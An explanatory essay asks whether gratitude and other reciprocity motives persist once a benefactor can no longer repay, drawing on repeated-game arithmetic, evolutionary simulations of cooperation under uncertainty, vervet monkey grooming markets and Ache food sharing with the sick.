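# Whether gratitude and other reciprocity motives persist once the benefactor can no longer give anything back

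## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Reciprocity means answering help with help, or harm with harm. Most research on it concerns partners who can go on helping each other. The narrower question here is whether repayment, and the feelings behind it, persist once the helper can no longer give anything back.

Suppose a carpenter trained an apprentice, lent her his tools and found her first customers. Thirty years later, his hands are bad, he has closed the workshop, and she runs a business larger than his ever was. She may still visit him, drive him to hospital and send him money, or she may let the connection lapse. Which she does probably depends on why she was good to him when he could still do things for her. The carpenter is the benefactor, the one who gave help first, and the apprentice is the recipient. His capacity to return is his ability to reward or punish her in future,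 and he has lost most of it.

### Gratitude, indebtedness and self-interest

A reciprocity motive is any motive to benefit someone because that person has benefited you. The main ones are gratitude and indebtedness.

Gratitude is a warm response to a benefit that moves the recipient to want good for the benefactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on gratitude distinguishes being grateful *to* someone for doing something from a looser use of the word, as when people are grateful *that* it did not rain on their wedding day. Only gratitude to someone gives a reason to repay anybody. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* (Telech, 2026) adds that being better off because of someone is not enough. If a malicious person happens to further one of your aims, you may be glad of it, but you would not ordinarily thank him. Gratitude is a response to a benefit that someone gave out of good will.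 If that is right, the carpenter's bad hands don't change what the apprentice has to be grateful for, because he showed her that good will in the past. Whether her feeling lasts is an empirical question.

Indebtedness, the feeling of owing something in return, consists of guilt at having burdened the benefactor and a sense of obligation. Experiments on people who accept help from strangers support this division. The two components may change differently over time. Guilt depends on the burden the carpenter took on to help her, which stays fixed. Obligation comes partly from what he and other people expect of her. It could fade if he stops expecting anything, or grow stronger if all the neighbors can see that he needs help.

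Someone may also repay without either feeling. Instrumental reciprocity is repaying in order to receive more benefits, or avoid punishment, later. Intrinsic reciprocity is repaying because of what one received, regardless of the consequences. According to Sobel's *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (2005), an intrinsic reciprocator responds to kindness by caring more about the other person's welfare, enough to give up some of her own goods for it. An instrumental reciprocator can be entirely selfish, returning the kindness to keep a profitable relationship going or to build a reputation for reliability that will benefit her later.

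*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) gives two rules for when a player will accept a loss that helps a partner. Under the backward-looking rule, a player accepts a larger loss the more the partner has sacrificed in the past, regardless of the future. Under the forward-looking rule, the largest loss she will accept grows with the weight she puts on future payoffs, and at a weight of zero she accepts no loss. Removing future payoffs would therefore distinguish the two kinds of player, and this nearly happens when a benefactor can no longer give anything back.

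### Four changes that are easy to confuse

"Can no longer give anything back" can mean at least two things. The benefactor may have lost the ability to give, as when the carpenter can no longer teach, lend or recommend, though the apprentice could still use his help. Or the recipient may have stopped needing help, as when the carpenter is as good as ever but the apprentice has overtaken him, so his advice is worth little to her.

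The carpenter may also have lost the power to punish, which can outlast the power to give. A retired man with nothing to offer can still damage someone's reputation by talking to old customers. Finally, the relationship may have a known end. If the apprentice is emigrating in March, the carpenter may be able and willing to help or punish her through February, but he can't reward or punish her for what she does on her last day.

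Old age tends to bring all of these on together, so it is a poor test of any one of them. An experimenter can test each one better by changing it while holding the others constant.

### When repaying pays

Cabral and colleagues note that instrumental reciprocity follows the logic of the folk theorem in game theory, under which selfish players can sustain cooperation if they keep meeting and care enough about later rounds. Robert Trivers gave the classic biological version in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), where he modelled how natural selection could favour costly help to others while working against cheats who take help and return none. He applied the model to animals that clean parasites off other animals, to the warning cries of birds, and to people, in whom he thought emotions such as gratitude and guilt regulate the exchange. Ten years later Robert Axelrod and William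 Hamilton recast the argument as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. The simplest version here is the donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents as the most basic model of reciprocity. In each round, both players decide simultaneously whether to help. A player who helps loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. If both help, each gains b − c. Whatever the other player does, a player ends up with c more by refusing, so in a single round two selfish players both refuse and get nothing.

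Repetition changes this because a partner can respond. The best-known way of responding is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Let w be the chance, after any round, that the two will meet for another. The influence of expected later encounters on present behaviour is called the shadow of the future, and it grows with w.

Suppose the benefactor plays tit-for-tat, and the recipient is choosing between always repaying and never repaying. The first round is certain, the second happens with chance w, the third with chance w², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore 1 + w + w² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − w). A recipient who always repays earns b − c in each of them, or (b − c)/(1 − w) altogether. One who never repays collects b in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the benefactor stops helping too. (*Scaling the phase-planes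 of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sets out the same sums for two-player games with any payoffs.) Repaying is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, which simplifies to wb ≥ c, or

w ≥ c/b

A recipient who repays gives up c now for a benefit of b in the next round, which she receives only with probability w. A recipient who considers defaulting once and then making up for it faces the same comparison, because she would save c now and lose b in the following round.

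Now fix the cost of repaying at c = 1 and let the benefactor weaken.

| What the partner's help is worth (b) | Lowest w at which repaying pays | Average number of rounds at that w |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 1 or less | never | none is enough |

For an instrumental recipient to keep repaying at b = 1, the relationship would have to be certain never to end, and if b is below 1, no value of w is high enough. But she will usually have left well before b falls that far. If w is 0.6 and b is 3, repaying throughout is worth 5 to her and defaulting is worth 3. If b falls to 1.25, repaying is worth about 0.63 and defaulting 1.25, so she drops the benefactor even though the help is still worth more to her than what she gives back.

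The changes described above affect different terms in the condition. The term b is what the help is worth to the recipient, regardless of what the benefactor gives up to provide it, so b falls both when he can no longer give and when she no longer needs his help. These two cases are the same in the formula, though they may feel different to the person deciding.

If both players know which round is the last, then w, the chance of another round, is zero in that round, and neither player helps. Nothing either does in the round before can change that, so neither has a reason to help then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

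If the benefactor punishes a recipient who defaults with a penalty p in every later round, the condition becomes w ≥ c/(b + p). With b = 0, c = 1 and p = 2, repaying is in the recipient's interest whenever w is at least 0.5, even though the benefactor gives nothing. This assumes the recipient believes the benefactor would carry out the penalty.

The recipient has to guess all these quantities, and the carpenter may only be having a bad year. If she expects him to be able to give help worth 3 in four out of every ten rounds, his help is worth 1.2 a round on average, and repaying him still benefits her if w is at least 0.83. Evolutionary simulations of uncertain encounters develop this idea much further.

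The condition also concerns only payoffs, not what the recipient feels. If gratitude evolved because it was beneficial on average, as Trivers's account suggests, it could easily persist in a particular case after the benefit has ended.

### What else keeps people repaying

Suppose the carpenter can't give the apprentice anything or threaten her, and she still sends him money. She may be an intrinsic reciprocator, but her behaviour could also have other causes.

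If she were his daughter, kinship might explain her help. Natural selection can favour helping relatives who give nothing in return, and she might have helped her father however little he had done for her. Reputation might also explain it, because customers who see her looking after her old master may trust her more, and that reward comes from them rather than from him. Or she may hope for an inheritance, in which case he can still repay her, since a man too weak to work may own a house. She may also simply be fond of him after thirty years in his company, and might do as much for an old friend who had never done her a favour.

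Social pressure is harder to see from outside. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, te Velde and Weber, 2014) tested for it with the dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) divides a sum with another who has no say. In this version, the other player could first treat the dictator kindly or unkindly, and some dictators could avoid the sharing decision. Dictators gave more after a kind act, but the increase did not persist when they could opt out, and they opted out about as often after a kindness as in the ordinary game. The paper's statistical model of motives gives somewhat more support to reciprocity. By its estimates, the extra giving after a kindness comes from the dictators' own preferences, while pressure accounts for a significant part of all giving and is about equally strong with or without a kindness first. On either reading, people give back more in total than they want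 to, as the apprentice might when he drives the carpenter to hospital because the carpenter rang and asked.

Sobel discusses a case that looks like revenge, the negative counterpart of gratitude. Paul, an executive with more than ten years at his company, loses his job when business turns bad. He destroys vital documents on his last day and keeps sabotaging computer files until he is caught six months later. He may be retaliating, or he may always have wished his boss ill and held back for fear of dismissal. He may also want a reputation for not being pushed around, or expect a reward from friends or a future employer. Sobel thinks that "rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible," because one can usually construct a story that explains a single observation in the way one favours.

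The explanations predict different behavior when the circumstances vary. If Paul is after future returns, he should be less inclined to sabotage the older he is, because he has less time to benefit, and he may need people to know that he did it. If he is returning an injury, his age should not matter, he gains nothing from advertising his part in it, and he should go easier on a boss who had no choice. The same tests apply to the apprentice. If she gives money anonymously when she is about to retire herself, that is much better evidence of a lasting motive than a speech at the carpenter's birthday party.

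Malmendier and colleagues, reviewing earlier laboratory work, report that people reciprocate in anonymous, one-time encounters, which makes their motive seem intrinsic. But Cabral and colleagues point out that even in anonymous experiments, subjects may be following habits from ordinary life, where people usually do meet again. Such a habit could keep a recipient repaying for quite a while after her benefactor can no longer give anything back. We would expect the habit to wear off as she learned that nothing came back, but gratitude need not.

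If the apprentice stops helping the old carpenter, it is no safer to conclude that she had only ever helped him to get something in return. She may also think she has repaid him in full, have no money to spare, or be grateful without acting on it. Ideally, we would compare how she treats him with how she treats a second old carpenter, just as frail and just as dear to her, who had never helped her. Such a comparison is rarely available in real life.

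We can learn a good deal about any case by asking what exactly the benefactor had lost: the means to give, the power to punish, his usefulness to this particular recipient, or only the time they had left together. It also helps to know how sure the recipient was of the loss, whether she could have thought it temporary, who was watching, and whether the benefactor himself could see what she did. The last thing to establish is whether she then carried on as before, gave less, switched to a less demanding form of thanks, or stopped.

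## Simulated populations that cooperate without expecting a return

A recipient seldom knows for certain that her benefactor can no longer help her. An apprentice may misread signs such as her benefactor's unsteady hand or empty order book. If she keeps repaying a man who will never help her again, she wastes one or more repayments, but if she drops a man who was about to recover, she loses everything the two of them would have exchanged afterwards. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that when the second mistake does this much more harm than the first, natural selection produces creatures that lean towards cooperating.

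Delton and colleagues propose that when people in laboratory games give money to strangers they will never meet again, their generosity is a by-product of selection for ordinary reciprocity. Other researchers had explained it by culture or by competition between groups. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty*, give the example of a tired job candidate who refuses to share a taxi at the airport and discovers the next day that the stranger he turned away heads the department interviewing him. The refusal was reasonable given what he knew, but mistakenly refusing did him more harm than mistakenly sharing would have.

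The agents in these simulations have no history together, so none of them is repaying a debt. The results are relevant to gratitude only because the agents' partners, like a benefactor who can no longer give, seem to offer no future return.

### How the simulation works

Each run simulates 500 agents per generation for 10,000 generations. The program randomly pairs the agents and randomly assigns each pair to a one-shot or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both use the payoffs of the donation game, with c set at 1. A repeated game continues after each round with probability w.

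The agents have no direct information about whether their game is one-shot or repeated. Each receives a number for its partner, which represents all the cues that the two might meet again, such as a familiar accent or a meeting close to home. The number is drawn from a bell curve centred below zero in one-shot pairs and from an equally wide curve centred above zero in repeated pairs. The curves overlap, so a low number suggests a one-shot game but doesn't prove it.

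An agent combines this number with the true share of one-shot games in its world, which it knows from birth, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which kind of game is more likely. Its belief is therefore as accurate as the evidence allows. It then cooperates with one of two inherited probabilities, depending on whether it believes the game is one-shot or repeated. Agents that cooperate play tit-for-tat, and the others defect in every round.

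The program adds each agent's payoff to a baseline fitness of 10. Agents then reproduce asexually, with chances proportional to their fitness, and die. Offspring inherit their parent's values, with a 5% chance of a small mutation. The first generation almost always defects when it believes a game is one-shot and almost always cooperates when it believes a game is repeated. If acting on beliefs this way were the best policy, selection would leave those values roughly unchanged.

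### What evolved

It moved them a long way. The results below are for a benefit three times the cost, with half of all games one-shot.

| Chance that a one-shot belief is wrong | Average length of a repeated game | How often agents with that belief evolved to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

The chance of error falls as the two curves move apart, from 16% when they are two standard deviations apart to 7% when they are three apart. In the last row, agents cooperate almost half the time in games they believe will end after one round, and 93% of those games do end then.

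Delton and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of this kind, with benefits from 1.5 to 10 times the cost, repeated games averaging 2 to 100 rounds, and one-shot games making up 10% to 90% of the total. Agents who believed a game was one-shot cooperated more often as benefits grew and repeated games lengthened. The chance of another round accounted for about a third of the variation in outcomes, and the clarity of the cues for only about 1%. Cooperation mostly failed to evolve where the benefit multiplied by the chance of another round was less than the cost, which would have made reciprocity a losing strategy even in repeated games. Cooperation still evolved when agents sometimes defected by accident and cooperators permanently stopped cooperating with any partner who defected, but it was weaker, especially where 90% of games were one-shot.

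In another 3,000 simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe a game was repeated could evolve. Each agent inherited a threshold and cooperated only if its partner's number was higher, which led it to believe the game was repeated. With a benefit of three and the curves two standard deviations apart, the starting threshold of zero leads agents to misjudge 16% of one-shot games and 16% of repeated games. Selection lowered the threshold until agents cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated games.

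An apprentice like the agents whose willingness evolved would help the carpenter even while accepting that he can no longer give anything back, whereas one like the agents whose threshold evolved would help because he found it hard to believe that the carpenter had nothing left to give.

### Why a small chance is enough

A simplified version shows where the numbers come from. Let q be the chance that a game is repeated and n the average number of rounds if it is, and suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat. An agent that cooperates earns b − c in the first round and, with chance q, the same again in n − 1 further rounds. An agent that defects earns b once. Cooperating pays when

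(b − c) + q(n − 1)(b − c) > b

Subtracting b − c from both sides leaves q(n − 1)(b − c) > c, so

q > c/((n − 1)(b − c))

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/(4 × 2), or 12.5%, when repeated games average 5 rounds, and 1/(9 × 2), or 5.6%, when they average 10. The chances of 16% and 7% in the table are above their respective thresholds. If the game is certain to be repeated (q = 1), the condition reduces to the earlier one, that w must exceed c/b.

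Partners in the simulation don't always cooperate, so the threshold has to be divided by the probability that they do. At the start, when agents who believe a game is one-shot still defect, a partner in a repeated game cooperates about 84% of the time. This raises the 5-round threshold from 12.5% to 14.9%, still just under 16%. The first mutants to cooperate more therefore have a slight advantage, and as they spread, the threshold falls back towards 12.5%.

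According to this calculation, an agent above the threshold should always cooperate, yet agents with a 7% chance did so only 47% of the time, most likely because of luck. Cooperating brings them a net gain averaging 17 in about one game in fifteen and a loss of 1 in the others. The average gain across all games is only 0.2, against a baseline fitness of 10, so a few lucky or unlucky draws can easily outweigh it.

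The benefit in the first round does not affect the result, because the partner provides it either way. The same threshold therefore applies to a benefactor who gives nothing today but may recover, as long as he would refuse to deal with a recipient who had abandoned him. Suppose the apprentice loses 1 by seeing the carpenter through a bad winter. If he recovers, they will have nine more seasons of exchange on average, each with a net gain to her of 2. Helping him is in her interest if his chance of recovery is above 5.6%. If he would recover only enough to give help worth 1.5 a season, before subtracting what she gives in return, the chance has to be above 22%. At 1.25 it has to be above 44%, and at 1.1 even a certain recovery would not make up her loss.

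### When the chance falls to zero

If the carpenter will never be able to give anything again, q is zero, and anyone who helps him loses c and gains nothing, however generous he used to be. Selection would favour a recipient who could recognise such cases without error and stop helping. The simulations are consistent with this, because the generosity that evolved in them depended on the risk of wrongly believing that an interaction was one-shot. If the curves were four standard deviations apart, that belief would be wrong only about 2% of the time. This is below the 5.6% threshold for games averaging 10 rounds, so selection would favour defecting whenever a player believed the game was one-shot.

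The simulated agents cannot learn, and their inherited values stay fixed for life. If we moved the population that cooperates 87% of the time when its members believe a game is one-shot to a world where every game ends after one round, they would keep cooperating at the same rate, at a loss. Only selection over many generations would lower the rate. Sznycer, Delton and colleagues make a similar point about people in *The ecological rationality of helping others* (2019), arguing that human motives respond to cues that predicted an advantage for our ancestors, whether or not a particular relationship is likely to be beneficial now. If gratitude works like this, the apprentice could know that the carpenter has nothing left to give and still want to help him.

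Whether such a motive would persist as another round became less likely depends on its design. Agents whose willingness to cooperate evolved have a single probability of cooperating whenever they believe a game is one-shot, so they would cooperate 87% of the time whether the chance of another round was 40% or one in a thousand. Agents whose threshold evolved stop cooperating once the evidence that a game is one-shot is strong enough. Their 60% rate of cooperation in true one-shot games implies that they stop when the chance of repetition falls below roughly 8%. Such an agent would help a benefactor who seemed to be failing but not one who was plainly dying. Delton and colleagues suspect that selection has acted on both motives and beliefs in people, and they leave the actual design to later research.

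They also stress that the chance of meeting again is never zero while both parties live. That is a good argument about strangers, but it is weaker for the carpenter, because the apprentice may be sure both of meeting him every week and that the carpenter will never work again. Our ancestors presumably saw many people go blind, lame or senile, and if the signs were reliable, selection could have produced an exception for such people.

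Researchers disagree about how finely people could have evolved to distinguish one-shot encounters from repeated ones. Delton and colleagues think that one-shot encounters probably made up far less than 10% of the total for hunter-gatherers living in bands, so selection would have done little to sharpen people's judgement. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, report the opposing view that ancestral people probably did meet strangers they would not see again, for example through trade and feuds. They add that people today cooperate less when an interaction will soon end, so the tendency to cooperate does respond to evidence about whether the interaction will continue.

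The same reasoning applies to whether anyone is watching. Delton and colleagues suggest that people can never be sure a refusal will stay secret. If a bad reputation would hurt a person far more than one unnecessary kindness would, selection should favour behaving well even when nobody seems to be watching. The apprentice might therefore keep sending money to a carpenter who is too confused to know who sent it, partly because her customers could find out if she stopped.

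### Partners who forgive

Cooperating on a small chance that a relationship will continue is worthwhile only if an early refusal would prevent later cooperation. In the simulations it always does, because an agent that starts by defecting never changes, and tit-for-tat answers each defection with another. McNally and Tanner objected in a letter published the same year that real partners are more flexible. Someone might refuse at first and begin to cooperate once it became clear that the relationship would continue, and the other person might forgive the refusal.

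Suppose an agent defects once and then always cooperates, against a partner who plays tit-for-tat. The agent saves c in the first round, misses a benefit of b in the second when the partner retaliates, and from the third round on both cooperate. The second round takes place with probability qw, so cooperating from the start is better only if qwb is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, q has to be above 42% when repeated games average 5 rounds and above 37% when they average 10. An agent with a q of 16% or 7% now does better to defect once and then cooperate.

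In their *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby agreed that flexible strategies might reduce the advantage of cooperating at the start, but held that selection would still favour it, only less strongly. That claim is too strong, because selection favours refusing below the 37% or 42% threshold. They also pointed out that a strategy that begins by refusing cannot explain why people are generous on the first move. They extended their argument to last moves, since people are often unsure which move is the last.

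Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, tested the objection by rebuilding the simulation. He reproduced the original result with the original strategies. When agents that defected could repent after the first round, one-shot cooperation became less common. He then added two more flexible strategies. One defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and keeps cooperating until its partner defects. The other, which 5% of the population could play at the start, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an agent that defects against it only in the first round saves c and loses nothing afterwards. With these strategies added, one-shot cooperation fell well below its starting level under all 750 combinations of settings and virtually disappeared under most of them. Agents came to defect in the first round even when they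 had strong evidence that the game was repeated.

Zefferman concludes that repeated encounters can settle into many patterns, some cooperative and some not, and that people therefore evolved to learn their own group's norms. On that view, whether the apprentice keeps repaying would depend largely on how the people around her treat old masters.

Delton and Krasnow replied that their account predicts the disappearance of cooperation. If the best opening in a long relationship is to defect, then mistaking a long relationship for a short one does no harm. They add that they had assumed that reciprocity already existed and had not tried to explain how it began. Their logic is sound, but it makes the result narrower than it first appears, because generosity without a return evolves as a by-product only where partners hold an early refusal against each other. The apprentice has less reason to help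 the carpenter through a hard year if he would gladly take her back after a year of neglect than if he bore grudges. Raihani and Bshary note that we need experiments on how readily people forgive a partner who begins badly and then improves.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) raise a broader challenge in *Super-additive cooperation*. They find that a class of reciprocal strategies that modellers usually leave out, which they call ambiguous reciprocity, undermines cooperation even when partners meet repeatedly. Competition between groups alone does not reliably support cooperation either. When their models combine repeated meetings with group competition, agents often evolve to return cooperation within their own group and to be uncooperative towards outsiders. The same pattern appeared in their experiment in Papua New Guinea. If they are right, a benefactor's membership of the group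 may affect whether repayment lasts, independently of anything he could give back.

### The banker's paradox

So far the recipient has only had to decide whether to help one partner. In practice her time and money are limited, and whatever she spends on the carpenter she cannot spend on someone with better prospects. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, compare this with the familiar complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. People who most need a loan are usually the worst credit risks. Similarly, a hunter-gatherer who is ill, injured or under attack needs help more than ever and is less likely than ever to be able to return it. Selection would therefore seem to favour deserting people when desertion is most likely to kill them.

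Someone in need can still be a good risk. Holding out a branch to a drowning man takes little effort and restores him completely, and because he values the help so highly, he may be a better investment than someone safe on the bank. Nursing a sick person for months takes far more effort, and the patient may die anyway. Tooby and Cosmides say that the investment is lost if the person dies, leaves the group, suffers a lasting fall in social position or becomes "permanently disabled."

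Tooby and Cosmides propose that people can protect themselves by becoming hard to replace. Suppose one friend provides help worth 5 a season, but others would provide 4.5 of it if she died. Another friend provides help worth only 3, but nobody else can offer it. A person would lose 0.5 a season if the first friend died and 3 if the second did, so it makes sense to put more effort into saving the second, even though she gives less. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expect people to have evolved a desire for others to value them as individuals, a tendency to cultivate unusual skills, and jealousy of anyone who offers the same things. They thought that ordinary social life showed many signs of these traits, but in 1996 they knew of no experiments on them.

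Tooby and Cosmides also describe how such ties can strengthen themselves. If you are irreplaceable to someone, that person has a stake in your survival. This makes them valuable to you, which gives you a stake in their survival, and in this way a slight preference can grow into a deep friendship. Help in a crisis is especially informative because fair-weather friends behave much like these deeper friends while times are good. Tooby and Cosmides think this is why such help moves people so deeply and why people often say they will never forget who gave it. This is close to an evolutionary account of gratitude, in which the feeling attaches to evidence of the benefactor's commitment as well as to the benefit.

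Strictly applied, Tooby and Cosmides's argument covers a friend's temporary need but not a permanent loss of the ability to help. The value of saving an irreplaceable friend is what you would lose without him multiplied by the chance that your help restores it. If that chance is zero, so is the value, however special he was. The mutual stakes also depend on what a friend may still do. Tooby and Cosmides write of a stake in a relative's survival and in the maintenance of "her ability to act on your behalf," an ability that a permanently powerless benefactor has lost.

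Sznycer and colleagues go further, saying that the value partners have for each other, such as easy coordination built up over years or a shared outlook, can sustain generosity even when little time remains, as when one of them is "grievously ill." This is consistent with the arithmetic as long as some future remains. If only one more exchange is possible but it is worth 10, helping is worthwhile when the chance of that exchange is above 1/(1 × 9), or 11%. If there will be no further exchange of any kind, no value of b is high enough. Their experiments did not test this case. They varied whether a stranger was in need and whether the stranger would make sacrifices for the participant. People gave more in response to either cue, but sometimes responded only to the willingness to sacrifice. The carpenter gave the apprentice plenty of evidence of that willingness when he could still work. If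 her motive responds mainly to such evidence, it could survive his disability, but we can't tell from a cue's effect on generosity towards strangers how long that effect lasts after a benefactor's decline.

People rarely lose everything they can offer. A person who can no longer hunt may still know the way to water or speak the neighbours' language, and Tooby and Cosmides count these as benefits to his companions even if he gives up nothing to provide them. A carpenter with bad hands may be the only person who knows how he built half the roofs in town, but this protects him only while his apprentice needs that knowledge and cannot get it elsewhere.

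## Monkeys and foragers who can no longer provide

Researchers can't take away an old hunter's skill to see who stays loyal to him, but they can change what a monkey is able to give. Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009) did this in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, with two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa's Loskop Dam Nature Reserve. Vervets repay many kinds of favour by grooming, or combing through another monkey's fur. Grooming takes time that the groomer could spend feeding or watching for predators, and low-ranking females usually groom others much more than they are groomed.

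### Paying a monkey for apples

Yong (2009) recounts in *Monkeynomics* that, after seven months of observation, the team set out a container with five pieces of apple visible behind a plastic mesh. They trained one low-ranking female in each group to touch the lid, which a researcher then opened by remote control. She would not touch it while a higher-ranking monkey was within about ten metres, so her superiors had to learn to keep back. The team used the method in three groups, one of them captive, and in each group between three and eight monkeys outranked the trained female, according to *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a study of parrots inspired by this experiment. The wild groups were probably small, since a companion study by Fruteau, Lemoine and colleagues, *When females trade grooming for grooming*, observed two South African vervet groups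 with four and seven females, which may well have been the same animals.

In the first step of the experiment, one female in each group could open the only food container. In the second, the team added another container, which a second low-ranking female could open. In the hour after a female opened a container, the researchers recorded how much grooming she received and gave.

All four providers came to receive more grooming relative to what they gave. In both groups, the first provider lost part of this gain when the second appeared, but accounts differ on how much. According to the research funder's press release, *Market value of vervet monkey falls if monoploy is broken* (2009), the others groomed her half as often. According to *Vervet monkeys*, a project page by the co-author Ronald Noë, her grooming ratio fell halfway back towards its original level. If a female went from 10 minutes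 of grooming to 30, losing half the grooming would leave her with 15 minutes, while losing half the gain would leave her with 20. The published result, a partial loss of the gain, fits Noë's version better.

Neither step took away a provider's ability to provide. The first female could still open her container after her rival arrived, so the experiment did not measure how the group would have treated her if she could not.

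It also doesn't establish why the monkeys groomed the first female. The press release describes the grooming as long-term planning, because the next opening was several days away. But the monkeys had eaten within the hour and may have been grooming her in return for that meal. Yong adds that in the second step the team cut the apple smaller and divided it between the two containers, so the first female was also providing less food each time. The grooming she received could have fallen for that reason, even if the monkeys ignored the competition.

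The result does count against one kind of lasting debt, in which the others repay everything a female has ever given them. By the second step the first female had fed her group more times in total than ever before, so the grooming she received should have held steady or risen, but it fell. It would have helped a great deal to add a third step in which the experimenters locked her container, left the rival's working, and counted the days until the grooming she received returned to its old level.

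### The market explanation

Fruteau and colleagues had used biological market theory to predict the fall. The theory treats cooperating animals as traders who can choose among partners. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that animals cannot sign contracts, so something else has to keep partners from cheating. They argue that the possibility of switching partners is often enough on its own. It also determines how much an animal gives in return for a service, since the animal will give less when several others offer the same service.

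In a repeated game between two fixed partners, a recipient's cooperation depends on whether the benefactor's help is worth what she does in return. In a market, it also depends on whether someone else offers better terms, so a benefactor can lose her even when he can provide as much as ever. Grinsted and Field (2017) tested this in the field in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*. Subordinate wasps forage for a dominant breeder in return for membership of her nest. When the researchers freed up nesting sites and supplied extra nesting partners across whole subpopulations, the subordinates foraged less, even though the dominants had as much to offer as before.

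Market theory predicts that a benefactor with nothing left to offer will receive nothing, because past benefits don't affect what others give now. The nearest natural case among monkeys is that of mothers, whom other females groom to be allowed to handle their infants. *Infant access and handling in sooty mangabeys and vervet monkeys* (Noe, Fruteau and van Damme, 2010) found that mothers received less grooming as their infants grew older, or when many infants were present at once. This fits the theory well but is little evidence about gratitude, because the females groom before they get access to the infant and so owe the mother nothing by the time it grows up.

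Market theory does take character into account. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* describes a good partner as both able and willing to help. An injured person has lost the ability but may still be willing, and a study of South American foragers allows a rough comparison of how much each quality matters.

### Who feeds the sick among the Ache

The Ache of eastern Paraguay lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the mid-1970s and now also farm. Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000), in *It's a Wonderful Life*, studied a settlement of 117 Ache from January to May 1998. They recorded 380 food distributions, noting who gave how much to whom. They also asked 50 adults about the last time an injury had kept them in bed, and who had fed them.

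Thirty-nine of the 50 described an episode. About six in ten episodes were illnesses, a quarter were injuries and the rest were births. The median episode lasted three and a half days. On average, the patient received 3.3 items of food from 2.4 people, 1.7 of whom were from outside the patient's nuclear family.

Gurven and colleagues called people generous if they gave away more than 87% of what they produced, which was the median share. They counted the top quarter of producers as high producers.

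| | People | Average share kept | Average amount given to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous high producers | 7 | 4.8% | 68.8 kg |
| Stingy high producers | 3 | 15.2% | 42.8 kg |
| Generous low producers | 12 | 5.5% | 10.1 kg |
| Stingy low producers | 17 | 31.0% | 3.8 kg |

Generous people received more food, and more meat, from more helpers. How much a person produced made little difference. In the two middle rows, the generous low producers gave others less than a quarter as much food as the stingy high producers did, yet they got more help when they were laid up. A helper who was thinking only of future meals should have preferred the stingy high producers. Gurven and colleagues infer that people were judging fairness, meaning what someone gives relative to what he has. Gratitude would produce the same result if it depends more on good will than on the size of the gift. But this comparison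 is weak evidence because there were only three stingy high producers.

Sugiyama and Chacon studied illness and injury among the Yora of Peru and the Shiwiar of Ecuador. As Gurven and colleagues report their argument, the best hunters hand out meat to secure food for the times when they are hurt, and others feed them because their skills are hard to replace. Yora men were sick or injured about 8% of the time, so they did need such help. The reasoning is the same as in the banker's paradox, and it implies that the best hunters should get the most help. The Ache did not follow that pattern. Their behavior fits better with Sugiyama and Chacon's expectation that people would also value a dependable deputy of no great skill.

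The Ache analysis compares how much a person gave to everyone with how much that person got from everyone. It does not show whether the people who helped a sick man had eaten his food, so it does not prove that people repay their debts to the sick. A neighbour who had never had anything from him might have fed him because he was known to be generous, or because she wanted to be known as generous herself. Kinship could also explain some of the help, since a brother or a grown daughter in another household counts as an outsider.

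Timing is also a problem. The researchers measured generosity over five months of 1998. The median illness had happened 30 days before the interview, but one had happened 14 years before. Two generous people had been ill for much longer than the rest, one for two months and the other for four years. These two account for the link between long illnesses and more help. Without them, the difference between generous and stingy people shrank but did not disappear.

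Age and sex mattered too. Men aged 35 or under received an average of 4.9 food items from 3.4 people, while women over 35 received 2.3 items from 1.7 people. Gurven and colleagues relate this difference to each group's standing on Ache reservations. We would also expect it if people invested in patients with many productive years ahead of them, though the two groups included only ten men and six women.

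### When the patient will not recover

The Ache patients were nearly all back on their feet within days, so their neighbours could expect them to share food again soon. Gurven and colleagues build this into a model of when feeding an injured person pays. Let V be the value of an amount of food, X the total that the able-bodied produce, N the number of people in the group and c the amount a helper gives the patient. Once well, the patient hands out a share s of the amount H that he produces. With a single patient, helping pays when

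V(X/N − c) + V((X + sH)/N) > 2V(X/N)

A lean period followed by a better one is on the left, and two ordinary periods are on the right. In the simulations, a generous high producer in a group of 20 gives away 7.5 units of food per period, or about 0.375 per person. Counting only food, someone who gives up 1 unit to help such a patient gets it back after the patient has been healthy for three periods. It takes six periods if the patient is a generous low producer, who gives away half as much.

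If the patient will never be well again, the second term adds nothing and the helper loses c. Gurven and colleagues conclude that when help would not much improve a person's condition, as in a terminal illness, he is unlikely to get any, however generous he has been. The model predicts this, but their interviews did not test it. The case closest to a test is the person who was ill for four years. Others did bring food, but we can't tell from one case whether they had given up hope of a recovery.

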